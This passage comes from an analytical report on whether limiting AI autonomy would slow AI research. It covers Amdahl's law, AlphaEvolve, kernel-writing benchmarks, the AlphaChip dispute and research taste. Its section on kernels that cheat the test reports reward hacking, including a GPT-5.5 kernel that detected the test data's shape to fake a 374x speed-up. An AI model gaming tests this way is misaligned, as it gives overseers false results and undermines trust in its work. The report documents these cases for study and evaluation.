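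Newman accepted that choosing better experiments could compensate for some slow steps, but doubted that it could compensate for all of them. Even with well-chosen experiments, AI research still requires collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. He also expected AI to learn to carry out experiments long before it learned to choose them well.

One commenter suggested that people may be particularly bad at some critical step, and that an AI system that excelled at it could make research much faster than human experience suggests. Newman replied with an example in which research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is superb at 150 of them, good at 40 and no help with the last ten, those ten still account for at least 1% of the work, so the speed-up cannot exceed 100x. The commenter's point would hold if one step took up most of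 the time in human research, but Newman did not believe that any step does.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a stronger reply, based on how the forecast defines a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system is at least as good as people at every activity that could hold research up, and about 30 times faster. Even if it were no better than a person at Newman's last ten activities, it would finish them 30 times faster, which would raise the cap from 100x to 3,000x. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman agreed that he had misread the definition and withdrew his claim that the law would limit research after each stage. He still found the very high figures hard to believe, partly because the supply of computing power and data might not support them. Greenblatt also thought the figures were too high.

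Newman's concession does not extend to models without agency, because Greenblatt's reply works only if AI does every step. People who use a non-autonomous model still start the runs and carry back the results at human speed. For a 25x gain, they could keep at most 4% of their old work. For 2,000x, they could keep 0.05%, or about one hour of a 2,000-hour working year. Better choice of experiments would also help here by reducing how often a person has to step in, but the reduction would have to be extraordinary. The highest speeds in *AI 2027* are therefore very hard to reach with people in the loop. Gains of a few times are much easier, and even 10x is possible in theory if people give up nine tenths of their old work.

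### When the cap binds

The cap is firmest when every step takes a fixed amount of human time and researchers cannot skip any. A laboratory that requires a person to read and understand every program before it runs will reach a point where better coding models no longer help. It could then go faster only by hiring more reviewers or by running fewer, better-chosen experiments. Waiting for experiments to finish can also limit the pace of research long before human time does.

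Amdahl's law gives misleading results when someone measures the share of work people do today and treats it as permanent. In little more than a year, the share of pull requests that the software company's reviewers checked fell from nearly nine in ten to about two thirds. Part of that drop came from giving machines more authority, as the company began to route some code through AI review and automatic approval. But the reviews people still did also became more cursory, and more of them were approvals without comment. A company that ruled out automatic approval could therefore keep a person at every step and still let the time spent on each step shrink.

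Bodkin and colleagues propose preventing this with comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor would select a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, they would have to pause the work and hold back any release that depended on it until they could. This would stop companies from gaining speed by understanding less of their own research, but it would slow their progress.

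## Model-written kernels and algorithms

Human review slows research least in work whose results a program can check, and writing kernels is one of the clearest examples. A kernel is a small program that performs one mathematical operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two matrices (large tables of numbers). Training a language model involves running the same kernels many times, so faster kernels let a company do more training and run more experiments on the chips it already has.

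### Why kernels suit a model that only answers

Speeding up a kernel fits in a single request. An engineer gives the model a program that does some calculation, and the model returns a version meant to run faster. A test program then runs both versions on the same inputs, checks that the outputs match and compares the running times. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says kernel design is unusually well suited to AI partly because the results are easy to check.

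A model can fail often and still be useful here, because testing filters out the failures and each one uses only some computing time. Bad advice about a large experiment wastes much more. Human experts are also slow at this work. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *KernelBench* that FlashAttention, a fast kernel for a central operation in language models, appeared five years after the Transformer model design it serves. Adapting it to a new generation of Nvidia chips took two more years.

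### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by trial and selection, in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a program that runs each candidate and returns one or more scores. A fixed script then repeats five steps:

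1. It picks an earlier program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and some instructions.
3. A language model replies with edits, each giving the lines to find and the lines to put in their place.
4. The script applies the edits, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program.
5. The script stores the program and its scores in the database.

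The database favours high-scoring programs but keeps some variety so the search doesn't get stuck on versions of one idea. The system can start with tests that need little computing and save more demanding ones for programs that look promising. Even so, Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. They used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one that produced many proposals and a stronger one whose proposals were fewer but better.

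Besides timing kernels, the loop can run some machine learning experiments, as long as a score can show which result is better. In one illustration, the evaluator trains a small image classifier and measures its accuracy, and the model suggests a larger network and a different training method.

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, a 2023 system that could change only a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of model outputs, and gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of outputs, and works better with stronger models. When Novikov and colleagues replaced its pair of models with a single small one, the results got worse. This matters for the objection from research speed, because better reasoning makes the loop more productive even when the model has no more autonomy than before.

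### What Google gained from it

Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up an important matrix multiplication kernel for training Gemini. The kernel splits each large multiplication into smaller blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that picks the size. The rule affects only how the kernel divides the work, so changing it could not make the kernel's answers wrong. The engineers used half of their sample of matrix shapes for the search and kept the other half to test whether the rule also worked on shapes the search had not used. On average, the new rule made the kernel 23% faster than it had been with the rule written by experts, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

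These two figures allow a rough estimate of the kernel's share of training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast finishes in about 81% of the time, which saves 19%. If that saving shortened the whole training run by 1%, the kernel must have taken about 0.01 / 0.19, or 5%, of the run. The 1% is probably rounded, so the true share could be from about 3% to 8%. By Amdahl's law, even a kernel that took no time would shorten training by only about 5%.

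To gain more, engineers would have to repeat this on many other parts of the training code. If they made every part 23% faster, training would run 1.23 times as fast, well short of doubling.

AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster. Both speedups were for running a finished model on graphics processors (GPUs), so they freed chips that serve users but did not shorten training. Human experts confirmed that the final code was correct for all inputs.

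In Google's data centres, a scheduler assigns each job to a machine. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processors are still free, and no other job can then use them. AlphaEvolve produced a formula a few lines long that ranks machines by how much of their free memory and processing power a job would take. Engineers tested the formula in a simulator on recent workloads not used in the search, then deployed it across the company. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

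AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best comparable method, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to a standard search program, and the improved program found the method.

The savings in engineers' time may matter more than the 1%. Novikov and colleagues report that kernel tuning went from several months of work to days of automated trials, though Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the earlier figure at weeks. People still have to tell the system what counts as a good result. According to the announcement, researchers could set up most of the mathematics problems within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that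 would lead it to valid solutions. As Amdahl's law implies, once the trials are automated, writing the evaluator makes up a larger share of the remaining work.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, reports that the company now regularly uses the system to help design its AI chips. It also reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing temporary data storage, where earlier efforts had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models, though Klarna's code may have had more room for improvement than Gemini's. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

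Novikov and colleagues see the start of a feedback loop in these results because Gemini helped speed up the training of later Gemini models. They call the gains so far "moderate" and estimate that each turn of the loop takes months. They also suggest training the next models on what AlphaEvolve finds, which could add a second source of feedback.

### Whether a rule against agents would cover it

Google DeepMind calls AlphaEvolve a coding agent. The system fits much of the usual definition, since it works towards a goal over thousands of steps and runs code without asking anyone. But the language model inside it only responds to requests. It can't stop the search, run a different test or switch to another problem. It has no memory between requests, though the database largely makes up for this by supplying earlier attempts. An optional feature gives the model slightly more influence over the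 search by letting it suggest instructions for later prompts.

A rule that withholds agency could therefore allow AlphaEvolve or forbid it, depending on the wording. Suppose a search needs 5,000 proposals:

| Rule | Effect on the search |
|---|---|
| The model may not choose its own next step | None |
| A person must start every test | At one minute each, about 83 hours of human work |
| A person must read each program before it runs | At 15 minutes each, 1,250 hours, or about seven months of full-time work |

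The first rule leaves this route to faster AI research open. The second is a nuisance. FunSearch needed millions of proposals, and starting even one million tests at a minute each would take one person more than eight working years. But a person could start tests in batches and lose much less time, and the burden shrinks as models improve. Only the third rule would slow the search a lot, though the earlier evidence on code review suggests that people under pressure may not read very carefully.

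A ban on all automatic loops would cover too much. Engineers already used search programs that try many kernel settings without a language model, and few people would call those programs agents. The danger also depends on what the model's code can reach when it runs. If the evaluator is badly isolated, the model could affect the outside world through the programs it writes, even though it never chooses when to run them. A workable rule might allow fixed loops if people set the goal, the budget and the length of the search, and if the tests run on isolated machines. This would address loss of control but leave most of the speed-up in place.

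Restricting AlphaEvolve would achieve little, because other developers can build the same kind of loop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists several open-source systems that followed it, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. AlphaEvolve has also been generally available to Google's cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update to the launch post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

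### How well models write kernels

KernelBench, which Ouyang and colleagues introduced in February 2025, measures kernel writing more broadly. It has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. For each task, the model receives code written with PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and tries to write a faster replacement. A test program compares the outputs on five random inputs and then times both versions.

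With one attempt per task, even the best models beat PyTorch less than 20% of the time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 12% of the single operations, 36% of the sequences of operations and 2% of the complete networks. Ouyang and colleagues then put it in a fixed loop of ten turns, in which a script ran each kernel and returned the error messages and timings. Its success rates rose to 43%, 72% and 18%. Most of these successes came from the feedback, which a person could also have pasted in by hand, since DeepSeek-R1 never ran anything itself.

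Repeated attempts also helped, but not on every problem. DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same training in reasoning, rose from 4% to 37% on the sequences when given 100 attempts at each. On a group of 34 related single-operation tasks, it produced no correct kernels in 100 attempts.

Newer models do much better, though less well than the original test suggests. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in May 2026. Each model answered the same request five times without feedback, and the fastest correct kernel counted. On the original test, kernels from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of the seven, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. Under stricter conditions, they were slower than PyTorch, averaging 0.88 times its speed.

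Most of the drop came from a fairer comparison. Recent Nvidia chips have a faster mode for multiplying matrices, which engineers can turn on in PyTorch with one line of code. The original test left it off for PyTorch, so a kernel could look fast just by using it. Zhang and colleagues turned it on. They also checked each kernel on negative, larger and smaller numbers, which ruled out some kernels that had passed before.

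The kernels can still be useful despite an average below 1, because an engineer can keep the ones that beat PyTorch and ignore the rest. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on about half of the tasks: 52% of the single operations, 65% of the sequences and 32% of the complete networks. DeepSeek-R1 had earlier done far worse against an easier baseline, though the scores are not strictly comparable because it had only one attempt and its kernels ran on different chips.

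Other developers let the model run its own tests. In *CUDA Agent* (2026), a model compiles its kernels in an isolated environment, measures them and keeps revising until they are correct and fast enough. The model has more control over this process than in KernelBench's ten-turn loop or AlphaEvolve.

### Kernels that cheat the test

A model can get a high score without writing a better kernel, which researchers call reward hacking. The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in 2025. It used the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce about 30,000 kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) describes a follow-up paper in which Sakana found that such systems produce kernels that pass on the tested inputs but fail on similar ones. Excluding the tasks that the follow-up paper lists as contaminated cuts the reported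 average speed-up from 3.13x to 1.49x.

The problem also affected later research. To compare its kernels with Sakana's, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) had to check whether Sakana's fastest kernel for each task gamed the test or merely called PyTorch. If it did, the paper rejected it and moved on to the next fastest.

Some of the tricks exploit mistakes in the test. KernelBench ran the original program first, and *Kevin* (2025) describes how a new kernel could then reuse memory that still held the correct answer, so a kernel that computed only part of the result would pass. Running the new kernel first fixed this. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a model in training learned to get a false timing by splitting the work into additional parallel streams. The test measured an 18x speed-up although the calculation ran no faster.

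GPT-5.5 produced a more striking example in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The task was to write a kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others alone. The original test used no negative numbers. GPT-5.5's kernel checked whether the input had the same shape as the test data and, if so, returned it unchanged. The reported speed-up was 374x. The model wrote the kernel in a single answer without running any code, so withholding agency would not have prevented this.

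Cheating reduces the research speed-up because people have to do some of the work that automatic checking was supposed to remove. *CUDA-L1* warns that people often have to inspect the code carefully to notice the cheating. Better tests can catch known tricks automatically, as the negative numbers did here, but somebody has to think of those tests first. Google's engineers avoided much of the problem in the Gemini kernel by letting AlphaEvolve change only the block sizes.

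### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's standard test, in which Claude speeds up a small model's training code, has produced much larger numbers. The training runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. Clark lists the average speed-ups over the starting code:

| Model | Date | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5x |
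| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52x |

Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4x speed-up. It also warns against reading the results as real-world training speed-ups, because they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Specialists had already tuned Gemini's kernel before AlphaEvolve worked on it, which helps explain why AlphaEvolve cut training time by only 1%. It is more useful to compare models that start from the same code, and by that measure Claude improved greatly in 11 months.

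Claude ran and timed its own code in this test, so the 52x is not a result for a non-autonomous model. But a script could run each version and send back the timings, as Ouyang and colleagues' script did for DeepSeek-R1. Claude could then no longer choose what to measure along the way, for example to find the slowest part of the program. A script can supply some of that information too, so a non-autonomous model might still achieve much of the gain.

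## The AlphaChip dispute over chip floorplanning

Faster kernels get more work out of existing chips, but AI could also help design better chips. The best-known example is AlphaChip, a Google system that arranges the parts of a chip. Google says it has used AlphaChip on several generations of its tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips it uses for its Gemini models.

AlphaChip is much narrower than a reasoning model. It takes a circuit description and returns a layout, and an engineer decides whether to use it. If it works as well as Google claims, a system with no autonomy is already improving the hardware that AI runs on. But since the method appeared in *Nature* in 2021, chip design specialists have argued that older methods produce better layouts with far less computing.

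### How AlphaChip places the parts of a chip

Google's engineers divide a TPU into dozens of blocks, and a single block can have millions of parts. Most are standard cells, tiny circuits that each perform a simple logical operation. A block may also contain hundreds of macros, which are much larger parts such as memory arrays.

Macro placement, or choosing where the macros go, is a central part of floorplanning, the job of laying out a chip. Connected parts should sit close together because long wires use more power and delay signals, but packing everything tightly leaves too little room for the wires. There are far too many arrangements to try them all.

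Placement programs need to estimate a connection's length before anyone knows its exact route. They draw the smallest rectangle around all the points it joins and add the width to the height. For points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 5), the rectangle is 3 units wide and 4 units high, so the estimate is 7.

AlphaChip repeats four steps many thousands of times:

1. It starts with an empty grid, after a program has grouped the standard cells into clusters.
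2. A neural network places the macros one at a time, each centred on a square of the grid.
3. A simple physical simulation positions the clusters. Connected parts attract each other and overlapping parts push each other away.
4. A program scores the layout, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring layouts more likely.

This kind of learning by trial and reward is called reinforcement learning. The score depends on a "proxy cost", for which Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, give this formula:

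cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Wire length is the average estimated length, scaled to the size of the block. Density measures how full the most crowded tenth of the grid squares are, and congestion measures the demand for wiring space where it is highest. A layout with a wire length of 0.085, a density of 0.499 and a congestion of 0.835 has a cost of 0.752, and a lower cost receives a higher reward. A program can calculate this cost quickly, so it serves as a proxy for the chip's actual wire length, power use and timing. Engineers learn those only after commercial software has placed every cell and routed every wire.

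AlphaChip's developers can train the network on other blocks before using it on a new one, which they call pre-training. On Ariane, a publicly available processor design, a pre-trained network took six hours to reach a quality that one without pre-training approached only after 48 hours.

Researchers in this field call the network an agent because it learns to choose a series of moves. But those moves only change a simulated layout, so the network counts as non-autonomous in the argument about withholding agency.

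Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their co-authors at Google wrote in *Nature* in June 2021 that their method took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics", including power, performance and area. Their main evidence came from five TPU blocks. They compared the method with human designers and with two older kinds of program. RePlAce, from the University of California, San Diego, treats the parts as electric charges that push each other apart. Simulated annealing starts from some layout and makes small random changes, occasionally accepting a worse layout so that it doesn't get stuck.

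### Challenges from inside and outside Google

The earliest detailed challenge was "Stronger Baselines", a 2022 manuscript by other Google researchers and outside collaborators. They argued that simulated annealing beats AlphaChip when set up properly. Their tests used 20 TPU blocks and 17 public IBM circuits, according to *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023), a critical review of the evidence by chip-design researcher Igor Markov. On one IBM circuit, AlphaChip's layout needed about 60% more wire than RePlAce's. Markov blames this on AlphaChip's grid, which forces small macros apart when they could sit side by side.

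Google did not approve the manuscript for publication. An internal committee concluded that the experiments did not support the manuscript's claims. AlphaChip's developers say they gave the committee short scripts that got much better results from their method than the manuscript reported, and that these results beat the manuscript's version of simulated annealing.

Cheng and his colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, ran the main outside test. Google had released code for the method in January 2022 but supplied two important parts only as compiled programs, so the team worked out how they behaved and rewrote them. They then tested the method on six cases: three public processor designs, each in two manufacturing technologies. The same commercial software from Cadence completed the chip design from every layout and measured the result.

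Simulated annealing needed less wire than Google's method in five of the six cases, but Google's method had smaller total timing violations in four. Human experts did better than Google's method on the two larger designs. In the older technology, Google's layout for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, needed 42% more wire than the human one. Simulated annealing also reached a lower proxy cost than Google's method on all 17 IBM circuits.

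Cheng and colleagues also questioned whether a lower proxy cost means a better finished chip. In 15 layouts with low proxy costs, the correlation between proxy cost and final results was 0.26 for wire length and only about 0.05 for power and total timing violations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. A network that gets better at minimising the proxy cost may therefore not be designing better chips.

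One of their criticisms has since weakened. Google's code uses a rough starting layout from commercial software to form the clusters, and the San Diego team found that poor starting layouts led to about 7% to 10% more wire. The developers later repeated the clustering on a TPU block without a starting layout and saw no loss. When the San Diego team tested a newer version of Google's code on a different version of Ariane, it no longer found the effect.

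Markov's own review compares the published accounts, without new experiments, and lists what the *Nature* paper left out, such as how skilled the human designers were and how many macros each block had. The six hours did not include pre-training. The paper also reported better timing, although timing is not part of the proxy cost and can change a lot when a few macros move. With only five blocks, some of the reported advantage could be chance. These omissions make the claim hard to check but don't show that it is false.

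### The developers' reply and a new test

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had not run AlphaChip as the *Nature* paper described it. Their main complaint was that the team had not pre-trained the network. They compared a network that has never seen a chip to a Go program that has never seen a game of Go.

They also objected that the San Diego team had used too little computing power. The team had used 26 experience collectors, programs that try out placements in parallel to supply the network with examples, while the original work had used 512. It had also used half as many graphics processors and stopped training before the results levelled off. Its test chips used 45 and 12 nanometre manufacturing technologies, while the TPU blocks used ones below 7 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean newer technologies,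 in which wiring runs out of space sooner.

The San Diego team answered these points with new experiments in a revised version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), which covers developments up to November 2025.

| Objection | What the new test did |
|---|---|
| No pre-training | Started from a network that Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks and released in 2024 |
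| 26 experience collectors instead of 512 | Used 256 |
| 8 graphics processors instead of 16 | Kept 8, but processed as many examples at a time as the original work |
| Training stopped too early | Ran 400 rounds, twice the number Google's instructions suggest |
| Old manufacturing technologies | Added 7-nanometre versions of the test chips |

The team argues that using fewer collectors slows training without worsening the layouts, and cites a Google paper in support. It also ran tests on a version of Ariane, the only 7-nanometre design Google has published. AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761 on it, better than the 0.787 in Google's released results, so the team was probably running it correctly. Simulated annealing did better still, reaching 0.750.

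The results for two designs in an academic 7-nanometre technology don't clearly favour either side. The Ariane design is smaller than BlackParrot. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Method | Wire, Ariane (metres) | Wire, BlackParrot (metres) | Total timing violations, BlackParrot (nanoseconds) | Time, BlackParrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.01 | 8.88 | 1,449 | 58 hours |
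| Simulated annealing | 0.89 | 7.27 | 425 | 10 hours |
| RePlAce | 0.92 | 6.72 | 590 | 12 minutes |
| Cadence's commercial program | 0.84 | 6.10 | 240 | 39 minutes |
| Human experts | 1.18 | 6.52 | 357 | Under 12 hours |

AlphaChip used less wire than the human experts on Ariane but 36% more on BlackParrot. In seven of the nine combinations of design and technology, simulated annealing needed less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip, while AlphaChip had smaller total timing violations in six. AlphaChip also needed much more computing. Cheng and colleagues put the amount at 24 times that of simulated annealing for the 45-nanometre BlackParrot.

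The two sides also disagree about how AlphaChip compares with commercial software. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind study at Google in May 2020, in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had made them. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 with three ties, and another 15 to 1 with four ties. It produced the best layout more often than the human experts did. But Goldie and colleagues have not named the programs, because the programs' licences forbid public comparisons, and nobody outside Google can repeat the study.

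They also suggest that later commercial programs might have borrowed from AlphaChip. The San Diego team tested this with a 2019 release of Cadence's program, which predates the first public paper on AlphaChip. That release needed 0.88 metres of wire for Ariane, still less than AlphaChip's 1.01 metres.

The new test answers most of the objections to how the team had run AlphaChip, but it can't show how the method performs on TPUs. A network trained on TPU blocks may do worse on unfamiliar processors, and Google can adjust the method to its own chips. An academic 7-nanometre technology also differs from a real factory process. Google has not released the TPU blocks from the *Nature* paper, so outsiders can't check the most important comparison. On public designs, AlphaChip has not been shown to be superior, and most of the evidence suggests that it isn't.

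### Nature's investigation and the lawsuit

Andrew Kahng, the senior member of the San Diego team, has had several roles in the dispute. He helped develop RePlAce, and he has said publicly that he was one of the reviewers of the *Nature* paper. He also wrote a commentary introducing the paper in the same issue, and said there that he expected the chip industry to try to replicate the work. He withdrew the commentary in 2023, after his own team had attempted a replication.

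In September 2023 *Nature* added a note to the paper telling readers it was investigating, and began a second round of peer review. According to Goldie and colleagues, the journal finished in April 2024 and told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 it removed the note and published an addendum with more detail about the method. The journal's decision to let the paper stand is evidence against serious misconduct, but reviewers can accept a paper without repeating its experiments.

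Google announced the name AlphaChip and released the pre-trained network at the same time as the addendum. *Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that critics again accused the company of overstating the method's benefits. Markov's review appeared in the same magazine in November 2024. Goldie and colleagues object that Markov presented "Stronger Baselines" as an independent evaluation without saying that he had co-written it. They also complain that he did not disclose his job at Synopsys, which sells competing software, although the April 2024 version of his paper mentions the job in his biography.

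In 2022 Google fired a researcher who had worked on "Stronger Baselines" and had accused the leaders of the *Nature* project of fraud. He sued for wrongful dismissal under California's whistleblower protection laws, and Markov reports that the case moved ahead in August 2023. Goldie and colleagues quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that the researcher said he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. These filings show what each side alleged, but they do not establish fraud or show how good the layouts are.

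### Use in Google's chips

Google's strongest argument is that its engineers choose AlphaChip's layouts for expensive products. Goldie and colleagues list the layouts that went into finished designs:

| Chip | Date of the finished design | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU | October 2022 | 25 |

Google also adopted seven layouts for Axion, a general-purpose processor, in March 2024. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip saved more wire relative to the TPU team's own layouts with each generation, and that the chip company MediaTek extended the method for its most advanced products. Goldie said in a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, that a fourth generation of TPUs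 had also used AlphaChip.

Markov suggests that Google may have used inferior layouts to support its own research. The developers call this absurd, because the TPU programme costs billions of dollars and matters far more to Google than one paper. They have a point, because each block has an engineer or a team who must answer for any fault. Goldie recalls that these engineers were very sceptical at first. The developers showed them new results every week for about two years.

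Still, the number of adopted layouts does not prove that AlphaChip is better than the best alternative. An engineer may pick AlphaChip's layout because it beats one made by hand, even if simulated annealing or a newer commercial program would have done better. Nearly all the information about how Google uses AlphaChip also comes from Google. It is reasonable to believe that AlphaChip's layouts are in working TPUs, but much less certain that AlphaChip made those TPUs better.

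### Ricursive Intelligence

Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate all of chip design. The company announced its launch in December 2025 with $35 million from investors, and described a loop in which AI models design chips and the chips train better models (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). In January 2026 it raised another $300 million at a $4 billion valuation (SiliconANGLE, *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI*, 2026), and Nvidia's investment arm took part in the round.

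The company wants to optimise a whole chip at once instead of dividing it into blocks. According to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares para que la IA* (2026), Goldie talks of designing a chip in a week, which now takes between six months and two years. At that speed, companies could afford custom chips for uses that do not justify the cost today.

None of this has settled the earlier argument. CIOL's *Ricursive's $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* noted after the January funding round that the company's case rested on its founders' reputation and earlier work, and that it had no public benchmarks or products. Ricursive has since released a language model, Ripple-65B, which DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* describes as a general-purpose version of the model in its chip-design platform.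 The published scores come from the company and measure programming, so they provide little evidence about chip layouts. The model is also a poor example of what non-autonomous systems can do, because Ricursive built it for agents that carry out coding tasks in many steps.

Other researchers still treat placement as an unsolved problem for reinforcement learning. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that AlphaChip learns inefficiently from its attempts, and favours using expert layouts to learn what a good placement looks like.

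### What full vindication would mean for the pace of AI

Even if independent tests on TPU blocks confirmed all of Google's claims about AlphaChip, its effect on AI progress would depend on how much a better layout improves a chip and how much time placement takes.

The San Diego team's results show roughly how much layout affects a chip's quality. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, Cadence's layout needed 30% less wire than AlphaChip's but only 3% less power. The chip was meant to complete a step every 1.3 nanoseconds. Its slowest signal arrived 0.230 nanoseconds late with AlphaChip's layout and 0.144 nanoseconds late with Cadence's, so Cadence's layout would allow a clock about 6% faster (1.530 / 1.444). The gains would be similar if AlphaChip had produced the better layout. A gain of a few per cent is valuable to a company that spends billions on chips, but it would not noticeably change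 the pace of AI research.

Faster placement also saves less time than the change from months to hours suggests. Engineers still have to decide what the chip should do, design and check its logic, route the wires and correct timing errors. Mirhoseini herself says AlphaChip dealt with only one part of the physical design. Suppose a design takes 24 months and placement accounts for two of them. If placement took no time, the design would still take 22 months, a speed-up of 1.09x. The benefit could be larger if fast placement let engineers compare several versions of a chip before choosing one, because they might end up with a better design.

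Even if designing a chip took only a week, manufacturing it and installing it in data centres would still take time. Google finished Trillium's layouts in October 2022, and Trillium was still its newest publicly available TPU in November 2024. If design takes 24 months and getting a chip into wide use takes another 18, cutting design to one week would shorten the cycle from 42 months to a little over 18, so each generation of hardware would arrive about 2.3 times as fast. This assumes that AI can do every stage of design.

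Feedback through new chips would also be slow. Google finished its three TPU designs 13 months apart, so at that pace each cycle would take about a year, while AlphaEvolve's software loop takes only months. AlphaChip is also a weak example of recursive self-improvement, because a better TPU helps it train faster but does not make it better at placing macros. A general reasoning model could gain more from better chips, since it could use the extra computing power to improve at many parts of chip design.

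The critics' case leads to much the same conclusion about the pace of AI. If they are right, older programs already place macros better than AlphaChip, and do it in minutes. Engineers have used simulated annealing for this work since the 1980s, and placement has long been largely automatic, but chip design still takes years because of its other stages.

Denying the model autonomy would hardly slow this route, because a person already chooses the layout for each block, and that choice takes very little of the project's time. Winning the engineers' trust took much longer, about two years of weekly meetings, but the developers did not have to repeat that work for each new chip.

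## Whether models can supply research ideas and judgement

AlphaEvolve and AlphaChip both work on problems people chose, using scores people defined. Many research decisions have no such score. Someone has to decide which question deserves a month of work, and whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or the test was too small. Researchers call the ability to make these decisions well "research taste".

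### The parts of research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Picking a problem takes two skills, coming up with ideas and predicting which will work, and a person can have one without the other. Research taste therefore has four parts, and the earlier question about the learning rate involves all of them.

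| Part of research taste | In the learning-rate example |
|---|---|
| Proposing ideas | Suggesting that the rate should fall all the way to zero |
| Predicting which ideas will work | Estimating whether this will help more than other uses of the same chips |
| Designing a telling experiment | Repeating each run three times |
| Reading results | Noticing that the difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs |

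An experiment is telling if its result depends on whether the idea is right and not on luck.

A model can deliver all four parts as text. Advice about an experiment may fit in a paragraph, and a researcher can act on it in minutes. Good advice might save weeks of computing. So if models have research taste, preventing them from acting autonomously removes little of its benefit.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure the last two parts in computing power. A model has twice an expert's taste if it matches the expert's score with half as much computing power on successive experiments, so better taste has the same effect as extra chips for experiments. In their test, the model only plans each experiment. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs it and reports back, so the model's score depends only on its advice. The standard for each of the eight tasks is the best attempt by a human expert.

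### Ideas before and after anyone tries them

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best-known study of model-written ideas. It recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed a mixture of human and AI ideas without knowing which was which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel and slightly less feasible, but nobody had yet tried any of them.

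For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the same team had 43 researchers each carry out one of the ideas, chosen at random from a topic they knew. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the core method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the finished papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores are out of 10.

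| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

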